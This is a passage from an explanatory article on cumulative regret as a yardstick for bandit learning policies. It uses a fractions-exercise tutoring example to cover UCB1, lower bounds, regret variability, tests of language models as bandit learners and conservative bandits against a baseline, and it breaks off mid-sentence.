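# Cumulative regret as a measure of learning policies, and what it misses when outcomes have several objectives

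## What is cumulative regret?

Cumulative regret is the reward a decision rule gives up over a run of choices, compared with making the best choice every time. Statisticians and computer scientists use it to judge rules that have to learn which option is best while choosing among them, so that every trial of a poor option reduces the total reward. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, call it "the standard benchmark for comparing performance of bandit policies".

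### The bandit problem

Suppose an online tutoring service has three versions of a fractions exercise (A, B and C) and doesn't know which teaches best. Each new student works through one version and then takes a short quiz, which the service scores from 0 to 1. The service could split its students evenly among the versions for a year, but then two thirds of them would get an exercise that may be inferior. It could instead settle on whichever version looks best after ten students, but ten scores are weak evidence, and it might end up using a worse version for years.

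This is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. If a student does exercise A, the service gets no score for exercise B. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payoffs, so the options are called arms and choosing one is called pulling it. Each choice is one round, and the total number of rounds is the horizon, T. A learning policy is a rule that picks the next arm based on the results so far. It has to balance exploration, trying arms to learn about them, against exploitation, playing the arm that already looks best.

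In the simplest version, each arm has its own fixed distribution of rewards, and every pull draws a reward from it independently of all other pulls. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses this as its basic model. For the tutoring service, this means that students who arrive in March resemble those who arrive in September, and that one student's exercise doesn't affect another student's score. Slivkins calls the same assumption idealized for medical trials, and it is at least as idealized for the tutoring service.

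The quantity that matters about arm a is then its mean reward μ(a), the average score if the service gave that version to an enormous number of students. The highest of these means is μ⋆, and an arm's gap is its shortfall from that value, Δ(a) = μ⋆ − μ(a). The best arm has a gap of zero, as does any arm tied with it.

### The definition, and a second way to write it

Over T rounds, someone who knew the best arm and always played it would expect a total reward of T·μ⋆. The cumulative regret of a policy is the amount by which its own expected total falls short of that:

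R(T) = T·μ⋆ − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the policy collects, and E stands for the average over all the ways the run could turn out.

A little algebra turns this into a more useful form. Take a single round t, in which the policy plays some arm a_t. The policy chose that arm on the strength of earlier results, but the new reward comes fresh from the arm's distribution, so its expected value is just the arm's mean. The expected loss in that round is therefore μ⋆ − μ(a_t), the gap of the arm played. Adding up the rounds gives the total loss as a sum of gaps. Now sort the rounds by arm. If the policy pulled arm a N(a) times in all, that arm contributed its gap N(a) times over, or Δ(a)·N(a). The gaps are fixed numbers, and only the counts vary from run to run, so averaging over runs affects the counts alone:

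R(T) = sum over all arms of Δ(a) · E[N(a)]

Regret is thus the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls. Much of bandit theory rests on this identity because it reduces a question about rewards to one about how often a policy plays the wrong arm. For example, *A Minimalist Bayesian Framework for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) begins one of its regret proofs by splitting the regret by arm and then bounding the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm.

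### Two policies for the tutoring service

Suppose the true mean scores are 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.55 for C, and the horizon is 10,000 students. B is the best arm, and A and C each have a gap of 0.05.

Policy P gives each version to 400 students and then commits to the one with the highest average, which is B. Slivkins calls this type of policy Explore-First. Policy Q never uses C. It gives A to 1,600 students and B to 8,400, for example by trying each on 1,600 students and then keeping the better one.

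| Arm | Mean reward | Gap | Pulls under P | Loss under P | Pulls under Q | Loss under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 9,200 | 0 | 8,400 | 0 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 80 |

P has a regret of 40 and Q has a regret of 80. Regret is measured in the same unit as the reward, so P's regret is equivalent to 40 perfect quiz scores lost across 10,000 students.

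Regret on this problem ranges from zero, for always playing B, to 500, for never playing B and so losing 0.05 in every round. Picking an arm at random each time gives a regret of about 333, since two picks in three are wrong. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) also uses random choice as a reference point. Its test problems, like the tutoring example, have one arm that is better than all the rest by a fixed margin, though they have between 10 and 80 arms.

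Cumulative regret does not depend on the order of the pulls. P accumulates its whole regret of 40 within the first 1,200 students, but a policy that gave B to the first 9,200 students and an inferior version to the last 800 would have the same regret. For this reason Marković and colleagues also report regret divided by the number of rounds so far, which for P is about 0.033 after 1,200 students and 0.004 at the end. Cumulative regret also does not depend on which inferior arm a student gets, provided the gaps are equal, so 800 pulls of A add as much regret as 400 of A and 400 of C.

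A policy's regret also depends on the problem. If C had been the best version, with a mean of 0.60 against 0.55 for the other two, P would still have found it, with a regret of 40. Q would have had the full regret of 500 because it would never have tried C.

### Why measure from the best arm?

P collects an expected total of 5,960 and Q collects 5,920. On this problem, expected totals always rank policies the same way regret does, because regret is a constant minus the expected total. Lai and Robbins (1985) note when they introduce the measure in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* that maximizing the expected sum of rewards is equivalent to minimizing regret.

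Measuring a policy's reward against the best arm's removes the effect of the problem's difficulty and leaves the loss from not knowing which arm to play. This matters because, as Slivkins observes, some problems allow higher rewards than others. If the tutoring service used a harder quiz, so that the means dropped to 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, the same pulls under P would give a total reward of 1,960 instead of 5,960, but P's regret would still be 40. If all three exercises had a mean of 0.90, any policy would collect 9,000, so the large total would be no evidence of learning.

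Cumulative regret began with a problem in Robbins's *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), in which a player has two coins of unknown bias and a fixed number of tosses, and wins a dollar for every head. The problem was to decide which coin to toss next, not to test which was better once the tossing was over. Someone who knew the better coin would toss only that one, so Robbins took the difference between that coin's average winnings and the player's as the loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs".

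Robbins applied the measure to a simple rule: keep the same coin after a head, and switch after a tail. In the long run and for the worst possible pair of coins, the rule loses 17.2 cents per toss, whereas picking a coin at random and sticking with it can lose 50. The advantage nearly disappears when the coins have similar chances of heads, because the rule uses only the last toss, which is weak evidence of so small a difference. With chances of 0.55 and 0.60, Robbins's formula gives a loss of about 2.35 cents per toss, against 2.5 for the random pick. Robbins also showed that a rule can drive the loss per toss to zero if it uses all the past results and returns to each coin at increasingly long intervals.

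The word "regret" does not appear in that paper. Lai and Robbins used it in 1985, in quotation marks, for the total loss over the run, which they expressed as the sum of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls. They also proposed a "more worthy setting" than the casino, a clinical trial in which doctors must treat a long sequence of patients with several treatments of unknown efficacy. Total loss is a stricter measure than loss per toss because the average can approach zero while the total keeps growing. How fast the total must grow became the central question of the field.

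### Realised and expected regret

The definition uses mean rewards, but the tutoring service observes scores. Three quantities are involved, and their values can differ greatly.

*Realised regret* is T·μ⋆ minus the total score the policy actually collected, so it includes luck unrelated to the policy. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 around their mean, the total over 10,000 students has a standard deviation of 15. A policy that always played B, and so made no mistakes, would usually show a realised regret between about −30 and 30, and the figure would be negative in half of all runs. P's would usually fall between 10 and 70.

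*Regret computed from means for one run* removes that noise. For each pull, it adds the gap of the arm the policy played, regardless of the student's score. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy played a best arm in every round.

*Expected regret* is the average of that figure over all possible runs. It is the R(T) of the definition.

For P as described, the last two are almost equal. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and 400 students per version, P chooses wrongly in only two or three runs in a million, so nearly every run has the same pull counts and the same regret of 40. The two can differ much more when rewards are noisier. Suppose the service records only whether a student passed, with pass rates of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55. A pass or fail carries much less information than a score, so after 400 students per version, A or C is ahead of B in roughly one run in eight. P then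 gives an inferior exercise to the remaining 8,800 students. Its regret is 480 in those runs and 40 in the others, so its expected regret is just under 100, which does not match the regret of any single run.

An average can therefore hide a small chance of a large loss. According to *The typical behavior of bandit algorithms*, the literature is almost entirely about policies with small regret in expectation, and other aspects of the distribution of regret deserve attention too. In the pass-or-fail case, for example, a service that will run its policy once has good reason to ask how often the outcome is 480.

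A more demanding way to bring in the actual rewards is to compare the policy with whichever arm would have given the highest total reward in that particular run, luck included. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) starts from this version. Averaged over runs, this regret is never smaller than the regret computed from means, because the best arm in hindsight does at least as well as the arm with the best mean. If two exercises both had a mean of 0.60, with the same spread of scores as before, no choice between them could be a mistake. One would still come out ahead by chance, and every policy would show an average loss of about 8.5 for failing to foresee it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer the version with means for problems of this kind because they find it more natural to compete with the arm that is best on average.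 They also point out that random fluctuations in the hindsight version, which are of the order of the square root of the horizon, can hide the much smaller losses of a good policy.

Authors use different names for these quantities, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi reserve "expected regret" for the average of the hindsight version and call the average computed from means "pseudo-regret". Slivkins calls that same average "expected regret" and uses "realized regret" for the figure from a single run, computed from means rather than actual rewards. The 40 and 80 in the tutoring example are gaps times expected pulls, which is Slivkins's expected regret and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's pseudo-regret.

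Computing any version of regret requires the true means, and a learner that knew those would have nothing left to learn. Marković and colleagues therefore describe cumulative regret as an external quantity that the agent being measured cannot access. Researchers can calculate it exactly in a simulation, where they set the means themselves, and they can prove bounds on it that hold for every set of means in some class. The tutoring service could only estimate it, using the same scores that its policy used to choose.

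## How does regret rank learning policies?

Theorists rank learning policies by proving how fast each policy's regret grows as the horizon gets longer, and experimenters rank them by comparing their average regret on simulated problems. The two rankings often disagree. Both average over many runs, but a user such as the tutoring service will run its policy once.

### Growth rates

In the pass-or-fail version of the tutoring example, policy P has a probability of about 0.13 of committing to A or C, after which it loses 0.05 per student. Averaged over all runs, that is 0.0065 per student for as long as the service continues, so P's regret grows linearly with the horizon. Its regret is about 97 after 10,000 students and about 6,500 after a million.

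A policy that keeps learning can do better. Its regret may grow with the square root or the logarithm of the horizon, and in both cases the loss per student falls toward zero. When the horizon grows from 10,000 to a million students, its square root grows tenfold, while its logarithm grows by only half.

On any one problem, good policies achieve logarithmic regret. Square-root regret comes from choosing the hardest problem for each horizon T. Telling two arms apart takes roughly 1/Δ² pulls, where Δ is the gap, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pulls. Each pull of the inferior arm adds Δ to the regret, so learning which arm is better adds about 1/Δ in total. The regret also cannot exceed Δ·T. It is therefore small when the gap is large enough to detect quickly or so small that mistakes matter little. It is largest, at about √T, when 1/Δ and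 Δ·T are equal, which happens at a gap of 1/√T. For 10,000 students, this gap is 0.01 and the regret is of the order of 100.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that no policy can keep its worst-case regret below the order of √(KT) with K arms and T rounds. They describe a policy called MOSS that attains this rate. But its guarantee for a single problem depends on the smallest gap in mean reward between the best arm and any other, so one nearly optimal arm weakens that guarantee. The ranking of policies can therefore change depending on whether they are compared by worst-case regret or by their guarantees for a single problem.

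### UCB1 and its bound

UCB1 (short for "upper confidence bound"), from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002), is a standard example of a policy with logarithmic regret. It first plays every arm once. Before each later round, it gives each arm an index equal to the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times it has played that arm. It then plays the arm with the highest index.

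Suppose that after 1,000 students, A has an average of 0.55 over 250 students, B has 0.60 over 500, and C has 0.54 over 250. The bonus is 0.235 for A and C but only 0.166 for B, because UCB1 has tried B more often. Adding each bonus to its average gives indices of 0.785 for A, 0.766 for B and 0.775 for C, so the next student gets A even though B has the best average. As UCB1 plays A more, A's bonus shrinks until another arm has the highest index. UCB1 never drops an arm permanently, since the bonus of an unplayed arm keeps rising slowly with ln t.

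To bound the regret, Auer and colleagues count pulls. UCB1 can play an inferior arm only if at least one of these statements is true:

- The best arm's average is below its mean by at least its bonus.
- The inferior arm's average is above its mean by at least its bonus.
- The inferior arm's bonus is more than half its gap.

The bonus is large enough to make the two misleading averages very rare, and over a whole run they account for fewer than five pulls per arm. The oversized bonus is gone once UCB1 has played the arm 8 ln T / Δ² times. Adding these counts, multiplying by the gap and summing over arms gives a bound for any rewards between 0 and 1:

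R(T) ≤ 8 · (sum over inferior arms of ln T / Δ(a)) + (1 + π²/3) · (sum over all arms of Δ(a))

For the tutoring service, ln T is 9.21, so A and C each contribute 8 × 9.21 / 0.05, or about 1,474. The second term adds less than 1, so the bound is about 2,950. The bound is correct but useless here, because no policy can have regret above 500 on this problem. The corresponding limit on pulls of A is about 29,500, though the run has only 10,000 students. With gaps of 0.05, the bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about 71,500 students.

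### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Lai and Robbins approached the question from the other side and proved how much a good policy has to lose. Their theorem covers policies that do reasonably well on every problem in a class, in the sense that the expected pulls of each inferior arm grow more slowly than any power of T. For pass-or-fail rewards, the regret of such a policy, divided by ln T, cannot in the long run stay below

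sum over inferior arms of Δ(a) / kl(μ(a), μ⋆), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence kl(p, q) measures how much evidence one pull gives, on average, that an arm's pass rate is p rather than q.

The reasoning behind the theorem uses a second tutoring service, identical to the first except that A has a pass rate slightly above 0.60, which makes it the best version. B and C have the same pass rates at both services, so only pulls of A provide evidence of which service it is. A policy that does well at the second service must rarely overlook A there. Keeping that risk to about 1/T takes ln T of evidence, which is 9.21 here, and each pull of A provides only about 0.00515. At the original service, the policy therefore has to give A to about 9.21 / 0.00515, or 1,790, students. At 0.05 per student, that adds 89.5 to the regret, and C adds the same,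 for a total of about 179.

The figure of 179 is an asymptotic rate evaluated at T = 10,000, and a policy can have lower regret at that horizon, as P does with 97. The theorem does not apply to P, because P's regret grows linearly, and that regret exceeds the Lai–Robbins expression from about 25,000 students. Even a policy that meets the theorem's condition may have regret below the expression at a given horizon, because the theorem does not restrict terms that grow more slowly than the logarithm.

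UCB1's bound is about 16 times the Lai–Robbins expression. Auer and colleagues removed most of that difference with UCB2, a more complicated policy that plays arms in increasingly long blocks. KL-UCB, which bases its index on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, attains the Lai–Robbins rate for pass-or-fail rewards, according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi. KL-UCB therefore ranks first, UCB2 second and UCB1 third by their proved bounds for long horizons.

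That ranking compares guarantees, and the policies' actual regret can follow a different order. In experiments by Auer and colleagues, UCB1-TUNED, a variant that adjusts the bonus to the variance of each arm's rewards, did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every case and always slightly better than UCB2, but they could not prove any regret bound for it. In the tutoring example, choosing at random has an exact regret of 333, far below UCB1's bound of 2,950, but this is no reason to choose at random, because the bound is only an upper limit on UCB1's regret. Bounds can separate policies that eventually stop losing much per round from those that do not, and they can show that a policy's growth rate cannot be improved, but the tutoring service cannot use them to determine which of two policies will lose less over 10,000 students.

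### Ranking by simulation

Researchers can rank policies directly by regret in a simulation, where they set each arm's mean reward and so know the best arm and every gap. They run each policy many times with fresh random rewards, add up the gaps of the arms it plays, and plot the average running total against the round number. The policy with the lowest curve ranks first.

Auer and colleagues compared policies in this way on seven pass-or-fail problems, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 plays each. One policy was a version of ε-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the best average but sometimes picks an arm at random, with a probability that shrinks like 1/t. (If the probability stays fixed, regret is linear. Random picks for 10% of students would add 33 to the tutoring service's regret for every 10,000 students, indefinitely.) When tuned separately for each problem, ε-greedy nearly always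 performed best. With a poor setting, its performance usually degraded quickly, and no single setting worked reasonably well on all seven problems. The researchers also gave it the true gap between the best and second-best arms, which a real learner would not know. Even with good tuning, it did worse on two of the ten-arm problems, because it spreads its exploration evenly over all the inferior arms.

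The ranking also depends on the horizon and the noise, as P and Q show. With quiz scores, P has the lower regret, at 40 against 80. With pass-or-fail results, P has a 0.13 chance of committing to A or C, which would add 440 to its regret, so its expected regret is 40 + 440 × 0.13, or about 97. Q tries A and B on 1,600 students each and keeps the wrong one in only about one run in 500, so its expected regret is about 81 and it ranks first. But if the service had only 5,000 students, P would be ahead again, at 65 against 80. The two policies have equal expected regret at about 7,400 students. Q's lead also depends on C being inferior, since Q never tries it.

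The number of runs matters as well. Because P's regret is either 40 or 480, its average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 15, nearly as large as the difference between P and Q. In about one batch of 100 runs in seven, P would wrongly appear to be the better policy. With only ten runs, P has a one in four chance of making no mistakes and averaging a regret of exactly 40.

The tutoring service cannot plot such a curve from its own records, because it doesn't know the true means. It could still compare two policies by assigning students to them at random, since the difference in their expected rewards is also the difference in their regret. Noise makes the comparison hard. With quiz scores and 10,000 students under each policy, P's expected lead over Q is 40, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 21. With pass-or-fail results, the expected difference is 16, and luck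 in the students' results alone gives a standard deviation of about 70.

Estimating the regret of a single policy is even harder. If P wrongly commits to A, it is usually because B's average over its 400 students was too low by chance, and P collects no further results that could correct that average. The service would then tend to underestimate the gap, and therefore the regret, in the runs where the regret is 480.

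### Variation between runs

P makes its high-regret mistakes because it stops exploring after 1,200 students. Policies with the best possible expected regret have a similar weakness. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies policies that attain the Lai–Robbins rate. These include KL-UCB and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm from a probability distribution based on the results so far and plays the arm with the highest draw.

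For such policies, Fan and Glynn proved that the probability of a regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, up to values of x proportional to the horizon. A regret ten times as large is therefore only about ten times as rare. Large regrets most likely occur because the best arm gives poor rewards in its first few pulls and the policy then seldom returns to it. The average regret still grows only like ln T, but the average of the squared regret grows at least roughly as fast as T. More exploration makes large regrets rarer but raises the expected regret. Doubling the exploration in a UCB policy changes the rate from about 1/x to about 1/x² or better.

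The 1/x result depends on a condition that holds for essentially all continuous reward distributions but fails for pass-or-fail rewards. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) derives the exact rate for rewards with finitely many possible values. For two exercises with pass rates of 0.55 and 0.60, the formula gives a probability that falls like 1/x^1.15. Large losses are somewhat rarer than in the continuous case, but still far more common than under a bell curve.

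Runs can also differ in ways that do not affect regret. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, ran Thompson sampling 20,000 times on two identical arms, for 5,000 rounds each time. Because the arms were identical, the regret was zero in every run, but the number of pulls of the first arm varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. In their example, the arms are creators on a platform and the pulls are their traffic, so two equally good creators could end up with very different audiences by luck.

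Chen and Lu measured this variation by the standard deviation of an arm's pull count across runs, taking the arm for which it is largest. They showed that for long horizons a policy cannot keep both this spread and its regret small in the worst case. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, then proved a version for any finite horizon longer than the number of arms:

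(worst-case regret) × (worst-case spread of pull counts) ≥ C · T^1.5

The constant C depends on the range of the means and the noise in the rewards, but not on T or the number of arms. The result applies to any policy whose worst-case regret is at most MT/8, where the means lie between −M and M. A policy with the best possible worst-case regret, of order √(KT), must therefore have a spread of at least order T/√K on some problem. Wang and colleagues also designed a policy that comes within a factor of log K of the limit and has a setting for trading regret against spread.

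Chen and Lu explain the conflict through the number of times a policy pulls an inferior arm. If two arms are equal, each gets half the pulls on average. To keep regret low, a policy has to reduce an arm's share quickly as the arm becomes worse than the other. But the policy can't reliably distinguish gaps of similar size, so in some runs it pulls the arm as if the gap were larger than it is, and the number of pulls varies from run to run. Extra exploration makes large regrets rarer with only a small increase in average regret, but reducing the spread of pull counts requires a substantial increase.

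In the pass-or-fail example, P gives B to 9,200 students in 87% of runs and to 400 in the rest, so the standard deviation is about 2,960 students. The theorem gives no minimum for this standard deviation, because it doesn't specify the value of C and because the worst regret and the worst spread can occur on different problems.

### Finding the best arm and measuring the difference

If the tutoring service wants to choose one exercise permanently, its final choice may matter more than its losses while learning. Researchers judge that choice by its simple regret, which is the gap of the arm the policy finally recommends. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) proved in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* a lower bound on simple regret that increases as cumulative regret decreases. A policy with low cumulative regret rarely plays inferior arms, so it gathers little evidence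 about them.

The table compares P and Q against an even split, which gives each version to a third of the 10,000 students and then picks the one with the highest pass rate. The standard errors are for runs in which the policy ends with B.

| Policy (pass-or-fail results) | Expected regret | Chance of ending with a wrong version | Standard error of the estimated difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
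| P | 97 | 13% | 0.025 |
| Q | 81 | 0.2% | 0.014 |
| Even split | 333 | 0.004% | 0.012 |

The even split has by far the highest cumulative regret. But if the service then used the chosen exercise for another million students, P's mistakes would add an average of about 6,500 to its regret, while the even split's would add about 2. Q does well in every column only because the version it never tries happens to be worse.

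The last column matters to researchers who want to show that one exercise is better than another. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, point out that minimizing regret reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, because it leaves few observations of some arms. The true gap of 0.05 is about four standard errors under the even split and two under P. If the researchers had fixed these pull counts in advance, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the gap about 98% of the time with the even split and about half the time with P's counts.

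A policy that adapts to results also makes the statistical test for a difference between arms less reliable. When two arms are identical and one has an unlucky start, the policy plays it less, so its average stays too low while the other arm's average recovers from any bad luck, and the data show a false difference. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, found a false positive rate of 10.8% in one such case, instead of the intended 5%. Their correction simulates the same policy on identical arms to measure how large a difference chance alone produces, and it reduced the rate to 4.9%. They also propose that experimenters assign a penalty to each additional participant and choose the policy that best balances reward during the experiment against the number of participants needed for adequate power.

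### Regret tests of language models

Researchers also use regret to test language models as decision makers. The model reads a description of the problem and the results so far, then replies with its next choice. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models of the GPT-4 generation in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, mostly on problems where the model saw after each round how every option would have done. Regret grew more slowly than the horizon in most cases, though GPT-4 failed on some simple problems. Most of these tests left out the central difficulty of a bandit problem, because a learner that sees every outcome doesn't need to explore.

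More recent studies use bandit problems and compare the models with policies such as UCB1. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three fairly small models on a choice of three arms with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and varied the arms' names. It divided regret by its largest possible value, so that 0 means always playing the best arm and 1 means always playing the worst. UCB1 scored 0.15. When the names were random strings, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 on a problem described as a bandit. When the best arm was named "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", it scored 0.00, and with those two names swapped it scored 0.79. OLMo-3.1 32B chose the worst arm every time in a clothing recommendation task with swapped names, for a score of 1.00. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was less sensitive to the names, but misleading ones still raised its regret as high as 0.56 in one task.

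Qwen's regret of 0.00 is lower than UCB1's, but it isn't evidence that the model learned. Qwen chose an arm by its name, and the name happened to be right, much as Q does well when C happens to be inferior. Austin and colleagues could show this because they tested each set of names both ways and counted how many arms the model tried. They averaged ten runs per condition, so small differences between models mean little, but the effect of swapping the names is far too large to be due to chance.

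Other studies supplement average regret with measures of how runs differ. *DORA Explorer* (2026) reports the share of runs in which the model never plays the best arm in the second half of the run. For P with pass-or-fail results, that share would be 13%, which identifies the high-regret runs more directly than an average regret of 97 does. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), GPT-5 and two other models chose which agent to delegate to. The number of times they chose a given option in a run was usually near 0 or near the maximum of 50, while a UCB policy's counts clustered around a point in between. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled on one option after little trial and error.

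*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) scored five models on their final choice and on how they divided their measurements between new candidates and repeats, rather than on cumulative regret. Each model had 60 noisy measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000 in a simulated laboratory. On an artificial problem, every model ended with a worse candidate than a simple scripted rule did, but for different reasons. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75% to 94% of their measurements on candidates they had already tested, and so missed better ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent only 14% on repeats and often picked a winner because of one lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 44%, was closer to the scripted rules, and on one of two sets of real protein data its average pick was better than theirs, though its lead was uncertain. Cumulative regret could rank the same behavior quite differently,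 because measuring a good candidate repeatedly adds little regret per round even when it teaches the model nothing new.

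## How does a learner compare with a fixed baseline?

Suppose the tutoring service has for years given every student an older fractions exercise, with a mean score of 0.575, and A, B and C are possible replacements. The service wants to know whether a learning policy would do better than keeping the old exercise. Cumulative regret doesn't measure this directly, because it compares the policy with always using B, and the service doesn't know in advance that B is best.

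Researchers use the word "baseline" for both comparisons. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses it for the best sequence of actions the learner could have played. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) uses it for the revenue a company's current strategy earns. The practical difference is large, because a company can run its current strategy and measure the results, but it can't run the best arm until it knows which arm that is. From here on, "baseline" means existing practice, and "comparator" means anything a learner's reward is measured against.

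### Gain over existing practice

Let μ₀ be the mean reward under existing practice and Δ₀ = μ⋆ − μ₀ its gap. Existing practice never learns, so it loses Δ₀ in every round and has a regret of Δ₀·T. A learner's gain over the baseline is its expected total reward minus T·μ₀. Adding and subtracting T·μ⋆ gives

gain(T) = (T·μ⋆ − T·μ₀) − (T·μ⋆ − E[r₁ + … + r_T]) = Δ₀·T − R(T)

The gain is therefore the baseline's regret minus the learner's. The old exercise has a gap of 0.025, so its regret over 10,000 students is 250. With quiz scores, P has a regret of 40 and gains 210, while Q has a regret of 80 and gains 170. Choosing among A, B and C at random has a regret of 333, which is 83 more than the old exercise.

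The best arm's mean cancels out of the gain, so the service can estimate the gain without knowing which exercise is best. With 10,000 students under P and another 10,000 using the old exercise, a gain of 210 is much larger than the noise that makes P and Q hard to tell apart.

The next table changes the quality of the old exercise and leaves everything else alone.

| Mean score of the old exercise | Its regret | P's gain | Q's gain |
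|---|---|---|---|
| 0.550 | 500 | 460 | 420 |
| 0.575 | 250 | 210 | 170 |
| 0.594 | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| 0.600 | 0 | −40 | −80 |

Changing the fixed baseline shifts both gains by the same amount, so P leads Q by 40 in every row. But it can change whether learning looks worthwhile. If the old exercise is at 0.594, P is worth running and Q is not. At 0.600, the old exercise is already as good as B, so the service can only lose by experimenting. The percentage difference between the policies also depends on the baseline. P has half of Q's regret, but at 0.575 its gain is only 24% larger. Even when the gain in total reward is positive, one of the outcomes that make up the reward may get worse.

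### Early losses and break-even time

If existing practice falls short of the best option by any amount, a learner whose regret grows more slowly than the horizon will eventually overtake it. Until then the learner may be behind. Suppose P rotates through the three exercises for its first 1,200 students. Their expected total score is 680, against 690 with the old exercise, so P is 10 behind when it commits to B. It then gains 0.025 per student and needs another 400 students to catch up, so its break-even time is around 1,600 students.

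Comparing the regrets gives the same figure. P's regret stays at 40 once it has committed to B, while the old exercise's regret grows by 0.025 per student and reaches 40 at student 1,600. If the old exercise were at 0.59, the break-even point would be student 4,000.

Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, study learners that search for the best arm under a limit on their running loss against a known baseline. They show that when a learner rotates through a set of arms, its expected loss per pull is the average gap of those arms minus the gap of the baseline. For A, B and C, this is 0.0333 − 0.025 = 0.0083 per student, or 10 over 1,200 students. If the service had already dropped C, the average gap would be 0.025, and the expected loss from testing A against B would be zero relative to the old exercise. Exploration usually causes the most loss at the start, before the learner has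 eliminated the bad arms. Nouli and colleagues therefore let their algorithm use more of its loss allowance in the early phases.

Q tests only A and B. If it alternates between them, it stays level with the old exercise for 3,200 students and then pulls ahead. Q is therefore ahead of P until student 1,600, although P ends with the larger gain. If Q instead gave A to its first 1,600 students and B to the next 1,600, it would be 40 behind the old exercise after the first 1,600, but its final regret would be 80 in either case.

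A good final figure can hide such a loss because later gains cancel it, even when they go to different people. In P's case, the 800 students who get A or C during the test lose a total of 20 points compared with the old exercise. The 400 who get B gain 10, and the 8,800 who come afterward gain 220 because of what the service learned.

The organization may also be unable to wait. In Wu and colleagues' example, a company needs steady cash and can't let its revenue drop by more than 10% at any time. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) imagine a manager who shuts a learner down once its losses pass a threshold. A manager who reviewed P after 1,200 students would see that it had done slightly worse than the old exercise, even though it had just found a better one.

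A low regret bound does little to prevent a policy from falling behind the baseline. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, point out that a standard guarantee of order √T against every fixed choice also covers the baseline, but is no stronger for the baseline than for any other choice. For 10,000 students, √T is 100. If the old exercise is nearly as good as B, a policy with a low regret bound could trail the old exercise for the whole run.

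### Conservative bandits

Wu and colleagues made the baseline part of the problem. The learner still tries to minimize regret, but at every round t its cumulative mean reward must satisfy

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t

Here α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget, and the constraint holds as long as the budget never goes below zero. Playing the baseline adds α·μ₀ to the budget, and playing any arm with a mean below (1 − α)·μ₀ reduces it.

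With α = 0.1, the floor for the tutoring service is 0.5175 per student. Even A and C are above that, so the constraint would never affect P. With α = 0.01, the floor is 0.56925, and P breaks the constraint because after 1,200 students it is 10 points behind the old exercise, more than the 6.9 allowed.

P could avoid this by giving the old exercise to about 540 students before starting its test. Each of them adds 0.00575 to the budget, and the test uses up 3.1. Each also adds 0.025 to the regret, so P's regret would rise from 40 to 53.5 and its gain would fall from 210 to 196.5, but its total would never be more than 1% below the baseline's.

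That calculation uses the true means, which a learner doesn't have. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, replaces them with cautious estimates. In each round it goes through these steps:

1. It picks a candidate arm in the same way as UCB1, by the highest upper confidence bound.
2. It computes what the budget would be after playing the candidate, using a lower confidence bound for every new arm it has played and for the candidate.
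3. If this pessimistic budget is at least zero, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The lower bound for an untried arm is zero, so the algorithm can try one only if it would still meet the baseline requirement with a reward of zero. With α = 0.01, it gives the old exercise to 99 students and can try a new one on the hundredth. While the lower bounds stay at zero, at most 1% of students get a new exercise, as in a trial on 1% of the service's traffic. The share can grow once the new exercises have enough results to raise their lower bounds.

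Wu and colleagues proved that Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint at every round with high probability, and that its regret with K new arms is at most of order

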